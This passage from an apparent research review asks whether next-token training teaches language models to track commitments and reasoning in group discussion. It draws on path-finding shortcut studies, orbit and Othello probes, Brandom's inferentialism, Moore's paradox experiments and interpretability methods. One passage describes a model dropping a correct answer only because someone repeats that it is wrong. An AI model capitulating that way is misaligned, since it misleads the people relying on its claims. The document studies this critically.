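The shortcut also makes the first step harder to learn. To predict 4 without seeing 7, a model would have to look up what comes before the goal, which is also part of finding 7. Once the model can get 4 from the forward lookup, learning the backward lookup no longer reduces the loss on 4. The model then has to learn the whole backward search from the loss on one token, and a search that is only partly right does no better than guessing. If each step had ten candidate operations, a three-step search would have a thousand possible combinations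 and a ten-step search ten billion.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba, a different kind of network, on 200,000 examples for each shape of graph. The models fit these examples, but on new graphs of the same shape they were correct about 50% of the time with two paths and 20% with five, no better than chance. When the researchers put a wrong first step into the answer, the models nearly always followed that path to its end. More examples of the same kind wouldn't remove the problem, because the lookup works on all of them.

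Models did far better when they had to write the path backwards, since each step then takes one lookup. The researchers also tried replacing the answer in the models' input with uninformative tokens, so that the models had to predict every node from the graph alone. On most graphs, the models then couldn't fit even the training examples. The method worked on some easier graphs, and on one that the researchers examined more closely, the model learned the later nodes first, as the explanation predicts.

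This problem differs from the more familiar one, in which errors build up as a model generates text. With a 1% chance of error per token, a 200-token answer has about an 87% chance of containing at least one error. A program that checks the answer and backtracks might fix such errors, but it can't recover a first step that the model never learned to predict.

### The same shortcut in a discussion

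By turn 6 of the card discussion, Ruth's new proposal is easy to predict because Ines has argued against the 4, Tom has just brought up the 7, and nobody has questioned the A. A model that drops the card someone argued against and adds the one just mentioned will predict "A and 7" without checking either card against the rule. If Tom had instead recommended the K for a bad reason, the same model would predict "A and K".

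The harder inferences come at turns 4 and 5, when Ines finds a counterexample and Tom sees that the 7 could reveal one. The loss includes those tokens too, so it rewards predicting them. The worry is that the model learns little from a few hard tokens when it can predict the many easy ones without the same skills. Bachmann and Nagarajan make a similar conjecture about novels, though they didn't test it. A model might learn to resolve a conflict using a backstory it has already read, without learning to plan that backstory before introducing the conflict.

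Conversations differ from the path task in two ways that could help next-token training. A partial grasp of the card task can improve some predictions, whereas half of a correct search is useless for finding a path. For example, a model that has learned only that consonants can't break the rule can better predict what follows "suppose there's a K behind it". People also often state intermediate steps, and Bachmann and Nagarajan cite work showing that models trained on next-token prediction can learn otherwise intractable problems if the text spells out each step before the answer.

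But people often make a claim first and give the reason afterwards. Ruth proposes the 4 at turn 1 and explains it at turn 3, so a model must predict her choice before it has read her reason. This is closer to the path task, where the first step depends on a search that the text doesn't show beforehand.

### Coarser states that predict well

A model may also predict well while tracking something simpler than the true state. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the inductive-bias probe to test for this. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalize in some ways rather than others from only a few examples.

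The researchers start with a model that has learned to predict sequences, and choose a state that it ought to track, such as the position of the pieces in a board game. They create many small datasets in which arbitrary labels depend only on that state, and train a separate copy of the model on each. Then they check how each copy labels new sequences. If the model generalizes by state, each copy should give the same label to sequences that lead to the same position, and often different labels to sequences that lead to different positions.

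The inductive-bias probe tests whether a model relies on the state when it learns something new, whereas an ordinary probe tests whether a researcher can read the state from the model's activations.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of simulated planetary orbits. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then trained copies of the model on 100 small datasets whose labels depended on the Newtonian state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The copies often made different predictions for very similar states and similar predictions for very different ones.

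They also trained the model to predict the strength of the gravitational force, which according to Newton's law is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. A program then searched for formulas that fit the model's answers. It found five different formulas on five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. When a simpler learner had access to the true state, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

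In the board game Othello, the models' top predicted moves were legal about 90% of the time. Yet the transformer scored only 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. A transformer with no training on Othello games scored 0.71. For telling different boards apart, the trained transformer scored 0.62 and the one without Othello training scored 0.84. All five kinds of network in the study were more likely to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. Grouping boards this way is enough to predict a legal next move, but it leaves out differences that matter for other questions, such as who has more pieces.

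Two different states of a conversation can also lead to the same next remark. Ruth may drop the 4 because she understands the counterexample or because the other two disagree with her, and she might say "OK, A and 7" either way. A model that treats these as one state could predict her reply well. But if the group then moved on to a new rule, the model would have no basis for predicting whether she would repeat her mistake.

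These results are compatible with those of Shai and colleagues, whose small transformers represented belief states differently even when those states gave the same next-token prediction. A model's activations could contain such distinctions without the model generalizing according to them. Shai and colleagues tested for the distinctions in activations, while Vafa and colleagues tested how models generalized.

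Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbital failure to the way Vafa and colleagues turned positions into tokens. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the model had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates in a simplified version of the task, and added noise to the training inputs to make the predictions more stable.

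A transformer that could see 100 earlier positions then represented the shape of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly ($R^2$ ≈ 0.998), as in Kepler's geometric account. One that could see only the last two positions represented the gravitational force instead ($R^2$ ≈ 0.999), as in Newton's account. A model can therefore fail a test for Newton's account because it has learned Kepler's, which also describes orbits correctly.

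The transformers given more positions predicted orbits more accurately but represented the force less well. Liu and colleagues conclude that good prediction is necessary but not sufficient for learning the mechanism behind the data. This suggests that a model trained on dialogue may get much better at prediction without learning the structure researchers are looking for.

### What people leave unsaid

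Ines never explains how she worked out that Ruth had misread the rule, so the transcript used to train a model contains her objection but not the reasoning behind it. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how much of people's thinking is missing from their conversations with AI systems. They asked 1,058 people to do two tasks of their own choosing, each with a ten-minute limit, by chatting with one of 20 language models. During the chats, participants privately noted why they sent messages and how they reacted to the replies, producing 10,174 notes from 2,155 conversations.

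A language model then rated how fully the participants' messages covered these thoughts, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The average was 3.2 for the reasons behind a message and 2.0 for reactions to the assistant's previous reply. The notes contained 1,000 instances of dissatisfaction, and the messages contained 450.

Jin and colleagues also had three of the strongest models available at the time guess the thoughts from the conversation. On a similar five-point scale, the guesses averaged 2.9 for reasons and 2.5 for reactions, even though the models could see the user's next message, if there was one, when they guessed a reaction. When the same models wrote the user's next message, its similarity to the real one averaged 21.6 out of 100 without the notes and 30.6 with them.

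Unspoken thoughts affect what people say next, so inferring them can help a model predict the next token. But the low scores are weak evidence of how well next-token training works, because several thoughts often fit the same conversation. The models had also already been trained as assistants, and a reasonable guess at someone's next message can differ a lot from what they actually wrote. The study doesn't measure how well another person would have guessed.

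The participants may have reasoned differently because they were writing down their thoughts, and they could report only thoughts they were aware of. Most of the conversations were about everyday subjects such as travel and food, not arguments between people with equal standing. Some unspoken thoughts also matter little for inferential structure. Ruth's annoyance at being corrected may affect her tone, but not whether the K is a counterexample.

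### Changing the data or the objective

The path-finding failure depends heavily on how the task is set up. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, reproduced it on graphs with as few as nine nodes, then made the task learnable with ordinary next-token training. Hiding some of the earlier nodes in the answer helped, as did mixing paths of different lengths and giving the model a node partway along the path as its goal. These changes turn some examples into smaller versions of the full problem, so the model can learn the backward search in stages. Some of the changes left the shortcut available, so its presence alone doesn't explain the failure.

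Real text has some of this variety, including long and short arguments, quotations that start in the middle, and speakers who announce where they are heading. A large corpus might therefore teach a model to reason in stages even if each conversation reveals much of its answer. The corpus's variety would matter more than its size, since more examples of the original path task don't help. But Frydenlund's changes all worked less well as the graphs grew, and no one has shown that the variety in real conversations helps in the same way.

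In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested something like a speaker's announcement by inserting a later part of the path into some training examples, just before the difficult first step. On graphs with 2, 5 and 20 short paths, ordinary training gave 50%, 20% and 5% accuracy, while models trained with the insertions got every path right, even when they didn't write such an announcement themselves. On graphs with two longer paths, the best version reached 91% accuracy, but only when it first wrote out part of the path as a subgoal.

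Models also do much better when they have memorized the graph instead of reading a new one each time. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained models on all the links of one large graph and on some of its complete paths. The models could then find the first step of paths they had never seen as a whole, on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes and sometimes with 100% accuracy. This worked even when the path examples trained them only on the first step. Nodes on the same path had similar internal representations, so the models could compare the goal with the possible first steps instead of searching link by link.

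In the same way, a model might store general relations between claims that recur throughout its training text, such as that a counterexample defeats a rule. But the record of who has accepted which claims is new in each conversation, like the graphs in the original task. These results are therefore more encouraging about whether a model can learn general relations than about whether it can track what each speaker has accepted.

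Other researchers change the training objective. In multi-token prediction, extra output layers predict tokens further ahead from the same text. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that predicting one extra token raised accuracy on two-path graphs from 50% to 100%. On trees that branch at every step, where the lookup can't reveal the answer, ordinary training began to work, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings.

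Huang and colleagues explain this with a proof for a simplified two-layer transformer. The extra prediction trains the first layer to attend to the goal, and the second layer can then find the node that leads there. The benefit varies between tasks. Predicting seven tokens at a time raised accuracy from 10% to 87% on a logic puzzle, but only from 60% to 65% on an arithmetic puzzle. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that multi-token models with four prediction layers failed at path-finding on graphs with five longer paths, while a model that learned to predict the order of upcoming tokens succeeded.

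*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* trains a transformer to predict its own next hidden state. The modified model solved close to 100% of the path-finding problems on all three graph shapes tested. When trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, both the ordinary model and the modified one always predicted a legal next turn on familiar kinds of routes. But when two routes led to the same intersection and had the same destination, the ordinary model continued them identically in only 65% of cases, compared with 71% for the modified one. With random detours, 85% of the ordinary model's routes were valid, compared with 95% of the modified model's.

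The gains were much smaller on ordinary text. Models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, averaged 59.2% on standard benchmarks with the new objective and 58.8% without it. The new objective also made them slightly worse at predicting the next token. One possible reason for the small gains is that varied text already teaches most of what the extra objective would add. Another is that the benchmarks, which are mostly multiple-choice questions, rarely require a model to track a changing state. None of them tests joint reasoning, so they can't show whether the new objective would help a model follow a discussion.

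Frydenlund warns against drawing conclusions about natural data from graph searches, partly because the nodes are arbitrary labels. Words, unlike these labels, have meanings that could make the links between claims easier to learn. For the same reason, a model that solves every path-finding problem might still fail to detect that Ines's objection removes the support for the 4.

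## The view that reasoning together means answering for what one says

Suppose training avoided all these shortcuts and a model could predict the card discussion as well as anyone could. On a third view, it still wouldn't be reasoning with Ruth, Tom and Ines, because nobody could hold it to what it said. This view draws on Robert Brandom's inferentialism, a theory that explains meaning in language through the practice of giving and asking for reasons.

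### Keeping score of commitments

In Brandom's account, asserting something means undertaking a commitment. The other participants keep track of the speaker's commitments and of which ones the speaker is entitled to by having good enough reasons. Brandom calls this scorekeeping, following Lewis. Lewis described a single score for the whole conversation, but in Brandom's account each participant keeps their own score for everyone, including themselves.

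When Ruth says at turn 3 that there has to be a vowel behind the 4, she also becomes committed to the consequences, such as that a K there would break the rule, whether or not she has thought of them. *Inferences and Modal Vocabulary* (2020) gives the example that anyone committed to a figure's being rectangular is also committed to its being polygonal. Other inferences pass on only entitlement. A red sky in the morning entitles a sailor to predict a storm, but a rising barometer can remove that entitlement. Similarly, if Ines had solved such puzzles before, Tom would have some reason to trust her choice of cards, though a counterexample could still overturn it.

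At turn 4, Ines says that a K behind the 4 wouldn't break the rule. Her claim is incompatible with Ruth's. In *Action Norms and Practical Reasoning*, Brandom calls two claims incompatible when commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. Tom accepts the counterexample at turn 5, so on his score Ruth is still committed to turning the 4 but no longer entitled to it. Ruth may still consider herself entitled until she sees the point. When she drops the 4 at turn 6, the scores agree again. If she had changed the subject instead, she would still owe the others a defence or a withdrawal of her claim.

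On this account, the meaning of a sentence is its role in such inferences: what counts as a reason for it, what follows from it and what it rules out. Ruth therefore misunderstands what the rule means when she infers from "cards with a vowel have an even number" that cards with an even number have a vowel. Ines corrects her by rejecting that inference. Many of these inferences don't depend on logical form. The step from "this is an apple" to "this is a fruit" is good without a hidden premise that all apples are fruit. Brandom, following Wilfrid Sellars, calls such steps material inferences.

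Philosophers dispute what a commitment is. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, rejects Brandom's comparison of commitment and entitlement to obligation and permission, and doubts that commitment is a normative notion at all. *Commitment and Obligation in Speech Act Theory* treats the commitment in an assertion as an obligation to ensure that the assertion is true. On that account, Ruth has to give a reason for the 4 when the others ask for one, and she should also have made sure about it before she proposed it.

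### Contributions that only people answer for

If a chatbot took Ines's place and produced her objection word for word, Ruth could still follow the objection and drop the 4 because of it. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, accepts that such exchanges are real communication but argues that only people enforce standards of correctness and bear accountability in them, and that the chatbot's output has standing only if someone takes it up. If the objection were wrong and Ruth dropped a card she needed, she and whoever deployed the chatbot would be responsible.

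Fenoglio argues that a more capable model wouldn't change this. To undertake a commitment is to have a place in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you, and where you bear the consequences when they withdraw your entitlements. Drawing on Wittgenstein's remarks on rules, Fenoglio argues that a machine can produce correct sums without following the rule for addition, because following a rule requires a place among people who correct and justify what they do. No behaviour can establish that a system has such a place. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system one.

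But in Brandom's theory, people have commitments partly because others attribute commitments to them. If Ruth and Tom began to treat the chatbot as committed to its objection, it isn't obvious why that wouldn't be enough. Fenoglio answers that assessment must be reciprocal, so a participant must also keep score of the others. Researchers can at least test whether a model tracks what Ruth has claimed and whether she still has a reason for it. Fenoglio would count even perfect tracking as a causal process and not as scorekeeping, but the disagreement would then be about the word "scorekeeping" rather than what the model can do.

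The argument is also narrower than it may seem. Someone who reads the transcript the next day can work out who was committed to what at each turn without having any obligations to Ruth, Tom or Ines. A model might do the same. If Fenoglio is right, a model can't be a full participant in joint reasoning, but it could still predict the discussion and represent its inferential structure.

### Form, intention and meaning

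An older argument is about meaning rather than responsibility. In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on linguistic form can't learn meaning, which they defined as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and eventually replaces one of the islanders in the conversation. It manages small talk, but when the other islander faces a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't give a useful answer.

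The bear example's prediction about behaviour depends on how little the octopus has read. Large models learn from far more text, including a great deal about bears and improvised weapons, and they can answer such questions. The claim about intentions doesn't depend on the amount of text, but it leaves open how much evidence of people's intentions their words contain. The entailment theorems show that, under strong assumptions about speakers, one can infer some relations between meanings from the frequencies of texts alone.

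In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton sets out a related argument that critics of language models often make. It holds that linguistic competence requires communicative intentions, which models don't have, so models lack linguistic competence. The first premise relies on Grice's analysis of meaning, on which a speaker must intend the audience to form a belief, to recognize that intention, and to form the belief partly because they recognize it. Leighton accepts that models have no such intentions but objects that much human speech doesn't meet this standard either. A two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want" probably has no intentions about how a parent will recognize her intentions. When officials sentence a defendant or marry a couple, the meaning of their words depends on their role, whatever they privately intend.

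Leighton also follows the philosopher Huw Price in distinguishing a sentence's inferential role from its connection to things in the world. People who ask whether a model's words have meaning may have either in mind. Anyone can assess the inferential role of "A K behind the 4 wouldn't break the rule" without seeing a card. This role matters most for the puzzle, so a model with no direct connection to the world could still get the important part right. The connection to the world matters much more when Tom points at a card and says "let's turn that one".

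### The case for learning inference from text

The same theory of meaning can support a much more favourable view of language models. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that inferentialism fits these models better than theories in which sentences get their meaning from conditions in the world. If a sentence's meaning is its role in inference, and people show that role in how they use the sentence, then a large record of use is the right kind of evidence for learning meaning.

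Programmers wrote rules of logic into earlier AI systems, which handled everyday inferences badly. A language model is given no such rules and learns from use that being an apple goes with being a fruit, which is how one would expect a learner to acquire material inferences. Arai and Tsugawa add that a model has access to the truth only through people. If someone replaced every "apples are red" in the training text with "apples are rainbow-colored", the model would probably produce the second sentence.

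The apple example also shows a weakness in the argument. Brandom distinguishes what people do from what it is correct to do, but next-token training measures only what people do. A model trained on people's usual answers to Wason's puzzle learns a common mistake. It can still learn that the answer is mistaken, because the text also includes objections like Ines's, followed by withdrawals like Ruth's. The record of use is therefore better evidence of inferential role when it includes arguments and corrections as well as answers.

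Arai and Tsugawa find a source of norms in later training, where people compare a model's responses. A second network, the reward model, learns to give the response that people preferred a higher score $r_w$ than the other one's score $r_l$. Its loss on each pair is

$$-\ln \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

where $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13, and if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. These scores then serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Arai and Tsugawa compare negative feedback of this kind with the sanctions that, for Brandom, help to make some moves correct and others incorrect.

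Fenoglio thus starts from the same philosopher as Arai and Tsugawa but reaches the opposite conclusion. Arai and Tsugawa say that when a model states that something is true, it expresses a commitment within the conversation, whereas Fenoglio says that a model has no commitments to express. Which view is right depends largely on whether feedback in training is a sanction in the relevant sense. Like a sanction, it makes disapproved responses less likely. But the raters are usually not the people the model later talks to, and changing the model's parameters doesn't settle anything it owed to Ruth. The comparison also doesn't apply to base models, since next-token training has no raters.

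They acknowledge other gaps between the theory and the models. Brandom's account uses whole propositions, while a network computes with continuous numbers, and it is unclear whether models treat assertion differently from other speech acts. They argue mostly by comparing the theory with how the models work, and they call for experiments to test their case.

### Which parts an experiment could test

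According to Leighton, people who disagree about whether models speak mostly agree about what models do, but they start from different theories of meaning and so disagree about what speaking requires. Leighton argues that models are sensitive to norms but not responsible for meeting them. A norm-sensitive system adjusts when someone corrects it. A responsible speaker also recognizes a claim as their own and accepts being accountable for it.

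No experiment could show that a chatbot owes Ruth a reason, just as no recording of a wedding could show that the official had the legal power to marry the couple. But people who answer for their claims also behave in characteristic ways, and researchers can test for that behavior. When Tom asks why the 4 needs turning, a competent partner gives a reason that bears on the 4. The partner stands by the claim, and asserts nothing that conflicts with it, until a counterexample defeats the reason. The partner then withdraws the claim and anything that rested on it, but keeps the claims that the counterexample doesn't affect. A model that gives up a correct answer merely because someone repeats that it is wrong fails this test, whether or not the model can owe anyone a reason.

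Leighton's argument mixes the two kinds of claim. Leighton denies that models are responsible partly because a model may accept a correction about Australia's capital in one conversation and repeat the error in the next. It may also argue for an action in one conversation and against it in another, without showing any need to reconcile the two. Leighton illustrates these failures but doesn't measure how often they occur. People also repeat mistakes after a correction, and a developer could reduce such failures by giving the model a record of its past claims. Leighton replies that retrieving a claim is not the same as owning it. The objection then no longer rests on inconsistency, and better behaviour couldn't answer it.

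In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) tried to measure something close to entitlement in writing. Bakhshi compared 75 argumentative essays by experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by four AI models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, counting rhetorical devices and two kinds of caution: specific markers that limit a claim or point to evidence, such as "may" and "some studies suggest", and vaguer references to uncertainty or complexity. The models used the vague kind about twice as often per sentence as either human group (0.114 against 0.057 and 0.058). Their rate for the specific kind (0.242) was between those of the experts (0.283) and the non-experts (0.182).

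This suggests that models hedge in a different style from people, but is weak evidence about entitlement. The study counted expressions of caution without checking whether the writers had good evidence for their claims. A language model could do the labelling, and Bakhshi didn't establish how well the labels agreed with human judgment. The prompt also told the models to engage honestly with uncertainty. Nobody challenged the models afterwards, so the essays can't show whether they would have defended or withdrawn what they wrote.

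### Moore's paradox

If Ruth said, "We need to turn the 7, but I don't believe that we do," her partners would be puzzled, even though the 7 could need turning without her believing it. The philosopher G. E. Moore discussed such sentences in 1942. A common explanation is that someone who asserts a claim presents themselves as believing it, so the second half of Ruth's sentence denies the belief that she conveyed by asserting the first. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) used such sentences to test whether language models understand what an assertion requires of a speaker.

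The researchers picked 200 simple propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", from candidates that a language model had generated, and made three sentences from each. The Moorean sentence added "but I don't believe that", the coherent one added "but that's okay", and the contradictory one added "but it isn't". They told each model that someone called Robin had sincerely made the statement and asked whether it made sense. They tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 open models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, which had about 4 to 36 billion parameters. Each model answered both with and without writing out its reasoning first.

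The models accepted the coherent sentences most often, then the Moorean ones, then the contradictions, which is the order people give. Rewording the second half or inserting other material between the halves didn't make any family of models more likely to accept the Moorean sentences. When Robin was reading "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and then added her own comment, acceptance of the Moorean sentences rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning and by 40 without. For the coherent sentences it rose by only 6 and 15. So most of the models distinguish asserting a sentence from reading it aloud, which was one of Arai and Tsugawa's open questions.

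Zheng and colleagues then asked where these judgments come from. They used a theory in which a listener works out a speaker's situation by considering what the speaker would say in each possible one. Let $s$ be a situation and $M$ the Moorean sentence. Then

$$P_{\text{listener}}(s \mid M) \propto P(s)\, P_{\text{speaker}}(M \mid s)$$

If the speaker would never say $M$ in some situation, a listener who hears $M$ must rule that situation out, however common it is.

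The researchers described 12 situations that differed in the facts, in Robin's evidence and beliefs, and in whether she was asserting, reading, teasing or misspeaking. In one set of prompts, each model rated how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences in a given situation. In another, it rated how likely each situation was, given what she had said. The researchers could then check whether each model's ratings as a speaker were consistent with its ratings as a listener.

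As listeners, most models accepted some situations that they had ruled out as speakers. Suppose that inspections show a glass walkway to be safe, but it frightens Robin so much that she believes it isn't. Most of the Qwen models and all the Gemma and Haiku models predicted that she would say the walkway is unsafe, not "It is safe, but I don't believe that." Yet when given that second sentence, these models accepted this situation as one in which she might say it. Across the four families, listeners accepted between 2% and 34% of the situations that their speakers had ruled out. With reasoning, the range rose to between 27% and 58%. Three models without reasoning and one with it matched their speakers in every situation.

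The models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. Zheng and colleagues had another model classify the steps in 1,741 pieces of reasoning. When there was no special context, 70% went straight from a rule about assertion or a mention of the paradox to the verdict that the sentence made no sense. None went from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could properly assert. The Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning. The researchers conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers, though they note that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

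The mismatch may be smaller than these figures suggest. The researchers counted a speaker as never saying a sentence if its probability fell below a cut-off, which was between 4% and 15% depending on the model. Suppose a model's speaker says the Moorean sentence 10% of the time when reading aloud, 3% of the time in the walkway case and never in any other situation. If all situations are equally likely, a listener who follows the formula exactly should give the walkway case a 3/13 (23%) probability. With a cut-off of 5%, the test would still record a mismatch, because it treats the speaker's 3% as zero.

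Even so, the study shows how a model could keep track of commitments in familiar cases by applying a well-known rule. Philosophers have written about Moore's sentences for decades, but nobody has written about what Ruth may say after Ines's objection. The study also included no base models, so it doesn't show how much of this comes from next-token prediction.

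## What each view predicts and how tests can tell them apart

None of the three views comes with a list of predictions, but each makes some experimental results more likely than others.

| Question | If predicting dialogue requires modelling the reasoning | If training rewards shortcuts | If reasoning together means answering for claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model represent the conversational state and use it? | Yes, and more accurately as its predictions improve | It represents cues that usually go with the state, such as which card someone last objected to | Perhaps, but that wouldn't give it commitments |
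| Does its performance survive changes of wording? | Yes, as long as the model can still follow the inferences | No, once the cues and the inferences point to different answers | Either result is possible |
| Does the ability appear with a live partner? | Mostly, since the model can continue a conversation as a good reasoner would | Less often, because a live partner soon departs from the usual patterns | The model may behave like a responsible partner, but only people would answer for what it says |
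| Which training stage produces it? | Next-token training; later training makes it easier to bring out | Later training, or a change in the data or the objective | None, for Fenoglio; feedback from raters, for Arai and Tsugawa |

Experiments can provide evidence against either of the first two views, but they are relevant to the third only when they test how a responsible speaker behaves.

Sceptics can also accept some evidence of internal representation. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, distinguish two senses in which a model may have a "world model". A model has one in the weak sense if researchers can decode the state of the world from its activations. The strong sense also requires the representation to be coherent, affect what the model does and carry over to new situations. A model that relies on shortcuts could have a world model of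 a conversation in the weak sense, so tests need to check for the strong sense.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. To train one on the card discussion, researchers could run a model over thousands of similar discussions, save its activations at the end of turn 4, and label each discussion by whether Ruth's reason still stands. If $h$ is the list of activations, a linear probe computes

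$$p(\text{stands}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ again turns a number into a probability. Training adjusts only the probe's weights $w$ and the number $b$, and leaves the language model as it was. The researchers then test the probe on new discussions, preferably with different cards and wording.

A high score may only show that the probe itself has learned the task. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) checks for this using probes trained to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Its control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag and uses that tag wherever the word appears, so a probe can learn the tags only by memorizing them.

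A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones. A more powerful probe, with a hidden layer, got 97.3% and 92.8%. Its score on the real tags is weaker evidence about ELMo, because it could memorize almost any set of tags. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the probe with a hidden layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying models' internals, also treats low selectivity as a sign that the probe may be using irrelevant features. For the card discussion, a control task could give a random label to each letter that Ines might mention.

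*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) has a stricter definition of when a model encodes an answer. A probe must read the right answer from one text and the opposite answer from a minimally altered text, and control probes must do no better than chance.

Even a probe that passes these tests doesn't show that the model uses the information. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), researchers split a true/false probe into simpler features and removed some of them from the model. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour changed up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image models in which some activations affected the object count even though probes could barely read the count from them. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence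 that a model doesn't use the information.

### Causal interventions

To find out what a model uses, researchers change something inside it and see whether the output changes. One method is to block attention. When a transformer processes token $i$, it gives each earlier token $j$ a score $s_{ij}$ and turns the scores into weights, which determine how much information it takes from each token:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij} + m_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik} + m_{ik})}$$

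Normally $m_{ij}$ is 0 for every earlier token $j$. Setting it to $-\infty$ makes the attention weight zero, so token $i$ receives nothing directly from token $j$. *Back to the Question* (2026) does this in chosen layers and leaves every other connection unchanged. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) credits this method, attention knockout, to Geva and colleagues (2023).

If researchers stop Ruth's reply from attending to Ines's objection, the model's prediction may stay the same because Tom's turn already carries the information, so they should block every later turn from attending to the objection. If the prediction then changes, the objection affected it, but the model may have used only the fact that someone objected.

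Swapping activations, as described in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), is more precise. Researchers run the model on one text and save some of its activations. They then run it on a matched text, replace the same activations with the saved ones, and see how the output changes. Since the two texts differ in only one respect, any effect must come from that difference.

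The direction of the swap determines what it tests. If Ruth drops the 4 in one discussion and keeps it in another, copying activations from the first into the second tests whether they are sufficient to make her drop it. Copying from the second into the first tests whether the activations being replaced are necessary for her to drop it. Models sometimes have backup components that take over when others fail, so replacing activations that normally matter may have little effect.

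Even a successful swap can be ambiguous, because it may transfer a finished answer rather than information the model then reasons with. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, designed a swap that separates the two. In one text, Jeff is in the room with the football and Bill is in the hospital. In the other, Bill has the football in the kitchen. They copied an internal message from the second text into the first and asked where the football was. "Room" would mean that the message had no effect, and "kitchen" that it carried a finished answer. "Hospital" would mean that it carried who had the ball, and that the model combined this with that person's location in the first text. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used a similar swap to study how models track what characters believe. The predicted answer was again right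 for neither story.

### Altered dialogues

Researchers can also alter the dialogue itself, which doesn't require access to the model's internals. In *PragWorld*, Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues (2025) made seven kinds of small edits to conversations, such as adding or removing a negation, swapping two objects or changing "all" to "some". They then asked models yes-or-no questions about what was true in each version. Flip accuracy is the share of correct answers after edits that change the answer, and it is low for a model that overlooks the edited word. Invariant accuracy is the share of correct answers after edits that don't change the answer, and it is low for a model that overreacts to any change in wording.

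Under robust accuracy, an item counts as correct only if the model answers the original and every altered version correctly. A model that always says "yes" to a pair of questions with opposite answers gets 50% ordinary accuracy but 0% robust accuracy.

Robust accuracy is a demanding measure, so a model can score low without relying on a superficial cue. A model that gets each of four versions right 80% of the time, with independent errors, has a robust accuracy of $0.8^4$, or 41%, even though its mistakes are random. Evidence of a shortcut is stronger when the errors cluster in the versions where the cue gives the wrong answer.

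### Interactive evaluation

In an interactive evaluation, the model has to act with a live partner. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind (predicting what a partner will do) from functional theory of mind (responding well to it). They had older open models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always made the same move. When that move was rock, the models soon predicted it, but still played all three moves about equally often.

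Riemer and colleagues measure functional theory of mind by regret, the difference between the best possible total reward and the reward the model got:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t^* - r_t)$$

If a win scores 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, always playing paper against an opponent who always plays rock earns 100 points in 100 rounds. Playing the three moves equally often earns about 0, so its regret is about 100, however good the predictions are.

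A model can also fail to act on information about its situation. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's action with the best action given the beliefs that probes read from its activations. In a few cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then tried to walk into it. In the card discussion, the equivalent would be a model that still agrees to turn the 4 even though its activations show that the 4 has lost its support.

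A model can also fail with a partner because it can't do the task at all. In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested teams of models on household tasks in which each model knew different facts. They first gave every model all the facts and discarded any task the team still failed. In the card task, researchers could first check that a model working alone can tell whether a K behind the 4 would break the rule.

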